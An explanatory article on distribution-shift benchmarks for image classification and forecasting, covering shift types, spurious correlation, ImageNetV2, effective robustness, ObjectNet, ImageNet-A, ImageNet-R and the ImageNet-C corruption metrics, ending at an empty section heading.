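# Distribution-shift benchmarks for image classification and time-series forecasting

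## What distribution shift is and how a benchmark measures it

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as animal species. A time-series forecaster uses recent values of a quantity, such as hourly traffic on a road, to predict the next ones. Engineers build both with machine learning, fitting a model to examples with known answers (the training data) and checking it on examples they set aside (the test data). Usually both sets come from one shuffled pool, so they differ only by chance. Once the model is in use, its inputs may differ from the training data by more than chance, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner or a city closes a bridge.

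Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is tested or used on. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). A distribution-shift benchmark is a shared set of data and rules for measuring how much accuracy a model keeps when the data change in a known way.

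### Types of shift

Let X stand for the input and Y for the correct answer. In image classification X is the photograph and Y its class; in forecasting X is a window of past values, perhaps with the weather or the date, and Y is what comes next. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each input together with each answer. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, speak of dataset shift whenever P(X,Y) differs between training and test. They then sort the cases by splitting the joint distribution into factors, which one can do in two ways:

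P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(X|Y) the probability of an input given the answer.

Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from the online deep learning textbook D2L, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons. The pictures look different, but a cartoon cat still counts as a cat. A forecasting example is a model of electricity demand fitted to data from mild summers and used during a heat wave. The temperatures are unusual, but households respond to any given temperature as they did before.

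In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. During a pneumonia outbreak, a larger share of chest X-rays show the disease, but the disease looks the same on the film. Likewise, for a model that predicts tomorrow's floods from today's river gauges, a wet year may bring more floods but the same kind of readings before each one. Label shift can hurt performance because a classifier learns the base rates of its training data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues work through a case with one input feature and two classes, which are equally common in the training data and split 80 to 20 in the test data. The best dividing line between the classes moves towards the rarer one, but the trained classifier still uses the old line.

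Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. D2L's example is the name for soft drinks, which varies across the United States, so a photograph of the same glass might be labeled "soda" in one state and "pop" in another. In forecasting, two identical weeks of traffic counts, one from before a city introduced a road toll and one from after, will be followed by different counts. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) treats covariate and concept shift as the two common kinds in time series, and mentions policy changes and new technology as reasons a model of past financial markets may fail on future ones.

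No training method can withstand every possible shift. D2L gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap overnight. The inputs stay the same, so they can't reveal the change. Every method therefore relies on some assumption about what stays fixed, and a benchmark tests, in part, whether that assumption holds for one particular shift.

The three types also don't always fit real data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" only for cases where the other factor stays the same, and they set aside cases where both factors change as too hard to solve at the time. But a new hospital or a new year will often change both. The usual notion of a change in P(Y|X) is also ill-defined where the training and test inputs do not overlap, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows. For example, a training set with no cartoons does not determine the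 probability of "cat" given a cartoon, so the claim that this probability "stayed the same" comes from our knowledge of cats, not from the data.

### Spurious correlation

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the standard illustration of what goes wrong under distribution shift. A commercial image-tagging service returned "cow" with 99% confidence for a cow on an alpine pasture, but "cow" was missing from its top five tags for cows on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites the opposite mistake, a network that might label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Beery and colleagues show only three photographs, which illustrate the problem but are far too few to measure it.

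A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in training but not in every setting of use. Ordinary training has no way to tell such a link from a dependable one. The ordinary procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

minimize over θ: (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

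where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on one example. Any feature that lowers this average is worth using, whatever the reason it works.

The same feature can help ID and hurt OOD. One example is the task of telling cows from camels, a thought experiment that *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) popularized. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the animals in the familiar data stand on their usual ground, cows on grass and camels on sand, but only 30% do in the shifted data. A rule that uses only the ground is then right 95% of the time ID and 30% of the time OOD. A rule that uses the animal's shape, which is sometimes hard to make out, is right 85% of the time in both.

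| Rule | Correct of 1,000 ID photographs | Correct of 1,000 OOD photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ground: grass means cow, sand means camel | 950 | 300 |
| Shape of the animal | 850 | 850 |

Empirical risk minimization would favour the ground rule, which scores ten percentage points higher than the other rule on an in-distribution test set but lower on the shifted test set.

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a version of this from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to predict whether a digit was 5 or higher. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no classifier could score above 75% from the digit's shape alone. Then they coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and only 10% in the test set. A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the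 test set, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A rule that used only colour would have scored about 85% and 10%, so the network had evidently relied on colour. Another network, given the images in grey, scored 73.0% on the test set, so the digits had not become harder to read, and colour accounts for nearly all of the first network's drop in accuracy.

The cow example also shows that the type of shift can depend on what counts as the input. If X is the whole photograph, a cow on a beach is covariate shift, because the picture is unusual but the right answer is still "cow". If X is only the ground, it is concept shift, because the link between ground and animal has changed. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) cites an earlier result that fits this example. Covariate shift carries over to transformed inputs only if the transformation is invertible, and reducing a photograph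 to its background is not invertible.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for shift needs training data, an ID test set, a shifted test set, a metric, a rule for model selection and a baseline. The main experiment of Beery and colleagues has all of these in a simple form. It uses camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take pictures when triggered by heat or movement. The researchers drew nine of 20 camera sites in the American Southwest at random for the shifted test set and one more for validation, which guides decisions during training. At the other ten sites, pictures from odd-numbered days formed the ID test set, and most of those from even-numbered days formed the training data. This gave 13,553 training images, 15,827 ID test images and 23,275 shifted ones.

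The metric was the error rate, the share of pictures for which the model's first choice among 15 animal classes was wrong. Beery and colleagues trained a standard network, Inception-v3, in the ordinary way as a baseline, the reference that any cleverer method should beat. Because a network changes throughout training, they also needed model selection, which is the rule for choosing one trained model or setting and the data that the rule may use. They saved two versions of the network, the one that did best on validation pictures from familiar sites and the one that did best at the unfamiliar validation site. (The comparison of training methods in DomainBed depends largely on model selection.) The error was 19.06% at familiar sites and 41.04% at new ones.

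Background, the explanation in the cow example, is probably only part of the cause here. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, a wider gap in relative terms than before. The crops still include a little background, but lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary from site to site.

Holding out some camera sites is one of four common ways to obtain a shift. Each site is a domain, a group of data with a common source or condition. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that researchers usually shuffle such groups together, which destroys the information about how the data vary from source to source. Holding out a domain in effect avoids this shuffling, because it keeps that domain's data separate from the training data.

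One can also collect new data for an existing task, as with ImageNetV2, but this takes extra work and doesn't give full control over what changes. Altering existing data gives that control. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds of land or water, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Such changes are less realistic, however, and Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, warn that robustness to artificial changes does not necessarily carry over to shifts that occur in practice.

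The remaining way is to hold out a later period. This is the natural choice in forecasting, where the test data always come after the training data. It also works for images. Koh and colleagues train on satellite pictures from before a certain year and test on later ones. But several things often change at once over time. Beery and colleagues split their data by odd and even days because splitting at a single date added seasonal changes in vegetation and species to the change they wanted to study.

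All of these designs test OOD generalization, which means predicting correctly on shifted data. OOD detection is a separate task in which a system flags inputs that are unlike its training data and doesn't have to make predictions for them.

### Metrics

Accuracy is the share of test examples that a classifier gets right. Because it is an average, it can hide a failure on a small group. In the Waterbirds dataset, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a common way to compute average accuracy on such data, which is to weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set. With that weighting, a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose only about 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

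Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. An ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, which is correlated with gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Researchers must define the groups beforehand, however, and the metric misses weaknesses that cut across them. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call for evaluation to identify where a model generalizes well or poorly, as well as how well it does overall.

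A forecast is rarely exactly right, so forecasting metrics measure how far it is from the true value. If y is the true value and ŷ the forecast, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of |y − ŷ| and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (y − ŷ)². Suppose one forecaster is off by 2 vehicles in each of four hours, while another is exact for three hours and off by 8 in the fourth. Both have an MAE of 2, but their MSEs are 4 and 16. A shift that causes rare, large errors therefore shows up more strongly in MSE. Both metrics also depend on the scale of the series. If traffic doubles and percentage errors stay the same, MAE doubles and MSE quadruples.

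### Harder data or failed generalization

A drop in accuracy is ambiguous in the same way, because the model may have failed to carry over what it learned or the new test set may simply be harder. Koh and colleagues explain this with photographs of wheat fields, in which a model has to find the individual wheat heads. A model trained in Europe may score lower when tested in North America. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are hard for any model to pick out, including one trained on that region.

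Suppose the European model scores 80% on new European pictures and 60% on American ones, while an otherwise identical model trained on American pictures scores 65% on the American test. Then 15 of the 20 lost points are due to harder pictures, and only 5 are due to the shift. If the second model had scored 80%, the shift would account for the whole loss. A benchmark therefore needs an ID reference, a score that shows what was attainable without the shift. Koh and colleagues argue that this reference should, where possible, use the same test distribution as the OOD score, so that only the training data differ.

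There are seldom enough labelled images from the test domains to train a full model on them, so Koh and colleagues often replace only some of the training data with data from those domains. On the wheat task, the model trained on this mixture scored 63.3% and the ordinary model 49.6%. Density cannot explain the 13.7-point gap, because both models were tested on the same kind of images. The gap may understate the effect of the shift, since the mixed model has to fit both distributions at once.

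A reference that takes less work to obtain is the same model's score on held-out data from its own training distribution. Beery and colleagues used this reference when they compared camera sites seen in training with new ones. Such a comparison is fair if the sites are split at random and there are enough of them. Their split was random, and the two groups had a similar mix of species, but with ten sites in one group and nine in the other, some of the difference could still be due to chance. For ImageNet models, researchers also use effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy under shift with the accuracy expected of baseline models that have the same in-distribution accuracy.

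A good reference is harder to get in forecasting, because models cannot train on data from the future, and a benchmark that trains on part of the later period has less of it left to test on. One substitute is to score a very simple forecast, such as one that repeats last week's values, on the same periods. If a model's MAE rises from 10 to 15 vehicles while the simple forecast's rises from 20 to 30, the later period was probably just more erratic. If the simple forecast's MAE stays at 20, the problem is more likely to be the model itself. This check is rough, because a shift such as a new toll also increases the error of a forecast that copies last week.

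## ImageNetV2 and the ImageNet testbed of 204 models

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web, and most researchers use a version with 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had compared classifiers for almost ten years on the same images, which are officially ImageNet's validation set but serve as the test set in most papers. They had often tuned models on those images too, so part of the apparent progress could have been adaptive overfitting, in which researchers keep designs that happen to suit one particular test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test set, ImageNetV2, with the original procedure. They hoped to avoid any distribution shift, but accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and researchers have since used it as a benchmark for shift.

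### How Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set

Recht and colleagues took the candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site also used for ImageNet. They searched it in the same way and took only pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, because the appearance of some objects, such as mobile phones, has changed since then.

Many search results don't show the thing searched for, so people checked them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a grid of 48 images and the definition of one class. They selected every image that contained an object of that class, ignoring clutter and leaving out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of those workers who selected it. For example, if seven of ten workers select a photograph as a goldfish, its selection frequency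 is 0.7. Each grid also included at least six images from the original test set, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those images under the same conditions.

From this pool they assembled three versions of the new set, each with ten images per class, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. TopImages contains the ten images with the highest selection frequency in each class, and Threshold0.7 contains a sample of those with a frequency of at least 0.7. MatchedFrequency, the version people usually mean by "ImageNetV2", matches the distribution of selection frequencies in each class of the original set. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range.

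| Version | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

The changes are averages over all the models tested, relative to the original test set, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is the model's first choice, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the first five. Although all three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between TopImages and MatchedFrequency. That is roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet, the oldest, and a few models with accuracy similar to AlexNet's.

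### What the drop says about the models

On MatchedFrequency the model with the best original score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both sets, and the leading model slipped to third place. A straight line summarizes the relationship well:

new accuracy = 1.11 · original accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 80% accuracy on the original ImageNet images should therefore score about 68.6% on ImageNetV2, and a model with 60% should score about 46.4%. The more accurate model would lose 11.4 points and the less accurate one 13.6.

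This slope is the main argument against adaptive overfitting. Newer models come from more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, they should have lost more accuracy on the new images, but they lost slightly less. Sampling error is also too small to explain the drop, since with 10,000 images it is at most about one point either way. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, despite the efforts to match them to the old ones. They acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same number of points.

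They also showed how harder images alone could produce a straight line. Suppose each image has a difficulty d and each model a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy on that set is

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

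Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to the accuracy leaves (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is a linear function of skill. The same holds for a second test set with another μ and σ, so the two transformed accuracies are linear functions of each other. Every model scores lower on a set with a higher μ, but the ranking stays the same. Recht and colleagues offer this to illustrate how the pattern could arise and don't claim it is the true explanation.

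### Noise in the selection frequencies

Puzzlingly, the new images were harder even though their selection frequencies were, if anything, a little higher than those of the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the problem to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select an image, and matching on rough estimates introduces a bias even when the estimates are too high as often as they are too low.

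They compare it to matching two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that came up heads all ten times, about one in 1,000. Their records match those of the rigged coins, but they'll land heads about half the time on the next ten flips.

Flickr search results are like the fair coins, since many of them are poor examples of the class. If eight of ten workers select such an image, there is a good chance that it is a worse picture that got lucky. An ImageNet picture with the same score has already passed one selection by people, so its score is more likely to be too low. In symbols, if s is the true selection frequency and ŝ the measured one, then

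p(s | ŝ) ∝ p(ŝ | s) · p(s)

and p(s), the distribution of true frequencies, differs between the two sources. Pairing images with equal ŝ therefore tends to pair an easier old image with a harder new one.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which the true frequencies follow a Beta(α+1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which tends to give lower values, on Flickr. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set is then distributed like ImageNet and the rest like unfiltered Flickr. For α = β = 2 and ten workers, the Flickr share is 4/14, or about 29%. With 40 workers it is still about 9%, and no finite number of workers removes it entirely.

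To see how far this applied to the real data, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image, again without telling them which set it came from. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, reversing the earlier order. (Both numbers are higher than before, probably because this study admitted only workers with a good record.) When they repeated the matching on the original study's data with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise were causing it.

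They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNetV2 would be if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the original ImageNet images. Reweighting with the 40 new judgements per image reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those judgements are also noisy, though less so. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates the remaining bias by recomputing the result with one worker left out at a time, brought the gap to 4.6 points. An explicit statistical model of the noise gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

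About eight of the twelve points of lost accuracy thus come from harder images. The true share may be larger, because this estimate ignores other biases. For example, some workers accept images more readily than others, and the old images have passed two rounds of human judgement while the new ones have passed one. The correction also lowers the slope to 1.01 ± 0.09, which weakens the argument based on it. Newer models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than older ones, although they don't lose more either.

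ImageNetV2 images may not be harder for people, however. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people classified ImageNet and ImageNetV2 images about equally well. This result is compatible with ImageNetV2's lower selection frequencies if workers scanning a grid of 48 pictures miss some that they would classify correctly on a closer look. In that case, pictures with a low selection frequency are hard mostly for the models, and correcting for selection frequency hides part of a real weakness.

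### Effective and relative robustness

A harder test set lowers every model's score, so one can still use it to compare models with one another. This is what Taori and colleagues did on a large scale. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The models fall into three groups: 78 standard ones, 86 with some training method or design meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set. (These counts, from the paper, add up to only 194.)

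The 204-model study classes a shift as natural if the test images are unmodified photographs and synthetic if someone made them by altering existing images. The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames. The synthetic shifts include adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to make a model fail, and 38 kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and fog, many of them from the benchmark ImageNet-C.

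Comparing models by their accuracy under shift alone would mostly show which of them are better classifiers in general. Taori and colleagues therefore first worked out what to expect from a standard model. For each shift they fitted a line to the standard models, after transforming both accuracies with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. If x is accuracy on the ordinary test set and β(x) the expected accuracy under shift, the baseline is

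logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

where a and b come from the fit. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above this baseline:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test images and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted ones. Relative robustness compares a model f′, trained with some special method, with the same model f trained without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

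As an example with invented numbers, let a = 1 and b = −ln 2, so that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. An ordinary model with 75% accuracy has odds of 3 to 1. The shift reduces them to 1.5 to 1, or 60% accuracy. Suppose researchers retrain this model with three different methods.

| Model | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Baseline β | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 | – |
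| Method A | 80.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | +6.7 |
| Method B | 66.7% | 55.0% | 50.0% | +5.0 | −5.0 |
| Method C | 75.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Method A gives a better classifier, but one that is no more robust than expected from its accuracy. Method B has positive effective robustness, but it lowers standard accuracy so much that the original model does better even on the shifted images. Only Method C improves both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted images, as Taori and colleagues require of a useful method.

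### What special training and more data achieved

In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor guide to robustness on new photographs. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For adversarial attacks it was −0.05. Training a ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that add altered copies of the training images, raised its average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 58.3%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only went from −0.8 to −0.1 points. The correlation was higher for the two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52, so it depends on the shift.

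Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, mostly behaved like Method B. One of the video tests groups a frame with up to 20 similar neighbouring frames and counts the model as wrong if it misclassifies any of them. On the two video sets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points. These models were more consistent from frame to frame but less accurate.

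More training data helped more broadly than anything else, though the gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, several models trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points, and a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had 2.1. A network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2, and five BiT-M models, also trained on a larger ImageNet collection, were all below the baseline. Sampling error alone can change ImageNetV2 accuracy by up to a point, so the exact order of these models isn't reliable. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from the expected 8.6 points to 7.5.

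Taori and colleagues tried to find out why extra data helps. They trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, and on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change. Adding more images of the same kind therefore probably doesn't improve effective robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of the labels might play a part.

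These figures cover classifiers available in 2020 and are now dated. The testbed has no models like CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web.

### ObjectNet

The change from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 is hard to describe, whereas Barbu and colleagues decided in advance what ObjectNet would change. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari's *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* describes how they hired crowdworkers to photograph household objects in prescribed poses, viewpoints and backgrounds. For instance, a chair might lie on its side, which is rare in ordinary photographs. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, and its licence forbids training on it. It tests whether a model can recognize objects outside their usual positions and surroundings.

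Accuracy on ObjectNet was about 40–45% lower than on ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the test gave models whole cluttered scenes, while ImageNet pictures often show a single object. A model that answers "table" for a teapot on a table then counts as wrong. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) suggests that this difference alone could explain the drop. But Taori and colleagues note that Borji still found a substantial drop after accounting for problems with the labels, so clutter is probably one of several causes.

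Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari avoided this problem in their own test set, which contains 8,900 photographs that blind people took to learn what was in front of them. They allowed several labels per image and accepted a prediction if it matched any of them. More than a third of the images needed two to five labels. They also see an advantage in using these photographs because earlier test sets came from web searches or hired photographers and so lack some of the flaws of everyday use, such as poor framing.

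### ImageNet-A and the model that filtered it

ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded many pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature-observation site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They ran ResNet-50 on the pictures and removed those it classified correctly, as well as those where it gave the correct class a probability above 15%. This left 7,500 unmodified images. Because the images were selected by model error, ImageNet-A doesn't isolate any visual property, whereas ObjectNet controls pose and background.

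ResNet-50 must do badly on a test set made only of images it misclassifies, whatever its general quality. A second network with the same overall accuracy but somewhat different mistakes might classify 20% of those images correctly, while ResNet-50 would score 0%. Filtering with the second network instead could have reversed the result.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* reports that the ImageNet-A images, which were selected because they fool ResNet-50, reliably fool other models too. The testbed results still show the effect of this selection. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 (about 76%) scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the accuracy expected from guessing. Above that accuracy on ImageNet, each further percentage point went with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so a model that gains 16 points on ImageNet-A may be only two points better on ordinary images. Because of this change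 in slope, Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline in two pieces. They then found that methods meant to increase robustness had little effect on ImageNet-A.

They point to a similar case in Swag, a language benchmark for common sense whose questions were also filtered against existing models. The best model at publication scored 59% and a human expert 85%, but two months later a new model, BERT, reached 86%. A low score on a filtered test may therefore reflect the generation of models used for filtering more than the difficulty of the task.

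### Sketches, renditions and the case for augmentation

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain images of a kind that ImageNet's annotators were supposed to leave out. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images that matches the ImageNet test set in classes and is similar in size. A sketch has little colour or texture, so a model has to rely on shape. AlexNet classifies more than half of the ordinary test images correctly, but it scored 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch in the paper's experiments. A training method that discourages reliance on small patches of an image raised this only to 13.1%.

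Augmentation worked better. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) describes passing training images through random filters, which changes their texture but largely preserves their shapes. This augmentation raised AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 10.3% to 18.1%, a relative robustness of 7.8 points.

ImageNet-R (R for "renditions") has 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons, graffiti, sculptures or embroidery. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced it together with DeepAugment, an augmentation method, and compared augmentation with pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times as large as the usual training set. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 after each kind of training, on ImageNet-R and on ordinary images from the same 200 classes.

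| Training | Ordinary images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 93.0% | 37.2% | 11.4% |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 3.9% |

On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment combined with AugMix beat pretraining on ten times the data by almost ten points, although it did slightly worse on ordinary images. Synthetic augmentation can therefore help with images that nobody altered by computer. Measurements on ImageNet-R by Taori and colleagues agree with this result, although it seems to contradict their conclusion that such methods do little for natural shifts. They found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix and 22.7 points for an adversarially trained network, which also had a positive relative robustness of 5.7 points.

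The results differ in how far they generalize. DeepAugment with AugMix helped a great deal on ImageNet-R but hardly at all on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-A, probably because augmentation varies the texture and surface of training images, which also differ between a photograph and a painting. The ImageNetV2 pictures are ordinary photographs, and nobody has identified a visual change in them that an augmentation method could imitate. The results for extra data also call for caution. Models trained on more data had the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points, but large web collections may well include paintings and cartoons of the same objects, so these may not be a new kind of image for the models trained on them.

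## Corrupted images from ImageNet-C to LAION-C

ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of synthetic shifts, consists of images with defects such as blur, grain and heavy compression. It tests generalization only if models haven't been trained on such images, and large web collections contain them. Two benchmarks from 2025 offer alternatives. LAION-C uses distortions that should be rare even on the web, and CNS-Bench uses an image generator to gradually add snow to a picture or change its style.

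### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs for 15 types of corruption and applied each to the ImageNet validation images. The types fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which resemble the grain of photographs taken in poor light or the specks caused by bit errors
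- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption type comes in five severities, from barely noticeable to nearly unrecognizable, so there are 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Where possible, the programs also add random variation, for example by generating a new fog cloud for every image.

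Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supplied four extra types for tuning, including speckle noise and spatters of rain or mud on the lens. ImageNet-C measures average performance under common defects, whereas adversarial examples, which are chosen to fool a particular model, measure the worst case.

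### Mean corruption error

Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so the same error rate can be good for one corruption and poor for another. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet. If E(s,c) is the share of images that a model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

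where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet has an mCE of 100% by definition, and lower is better. A second version, the relative mCE, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so that it measures only the additional errors:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ (E(s,c) − E_clean) / Σₛ (E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet,clean)

The following invented example has only two corruptions. Its error rates are averages over the five severities, which give the same ratios as the sums.

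| Model | Clean error | Noise error | Brightness error | Average of the two | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Model A | 20% | 54% | 40% | 47% | 70% | 134% |
| Model B | 20% | 72% | 25% | 48.5% | 65% | 77% |

Model A has corruption errors of 54/90 = 60% and 40/50 = 80%, which average 70%. Model B has 80% and 50%, which average 65%. Model B has the better mCE even though it makes more mistakes in total, because AlexNet's low error on brightness gives that corruption more weight. The effect is larger in the relative version, where AlexNet loses only 10 points to brightness, so Model A's loss of 20 points becomes a relative error of 200%.

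The real weights are also uneven. AlexNet's error ranges from 56.5% for brightness to 92.3% for impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise, and almost four times as much in the relative mCE. These weights depend on how well one old network performed on each corruption, not on how often the corruption occurs in practice.

The normalization also obscures how many images a model gets wrong. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but multiplying its corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates shows that it misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted images, compared with 79% for AlexNet. Their error rates on clean images are 23.9% and 43.5%, so corruption adds about 37 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 35 for AlexNet. ResNet-50's relative mCE is therefore 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that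 robustness had barely changed between the two and that the better mCE came mostly from better overall accuracy. Some larger networks improved on both measures, such as ResNeXt-101, with an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

Adding up the severities also loses information, because a model that does well up to severity 3 and then collapses can have the same corruption error as one that is mediocre at every severity. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error next to the mCE, which solves the weighting problem but not this one. It also mentions that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so small differences between papers' results may mean little.

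### Why the test aged

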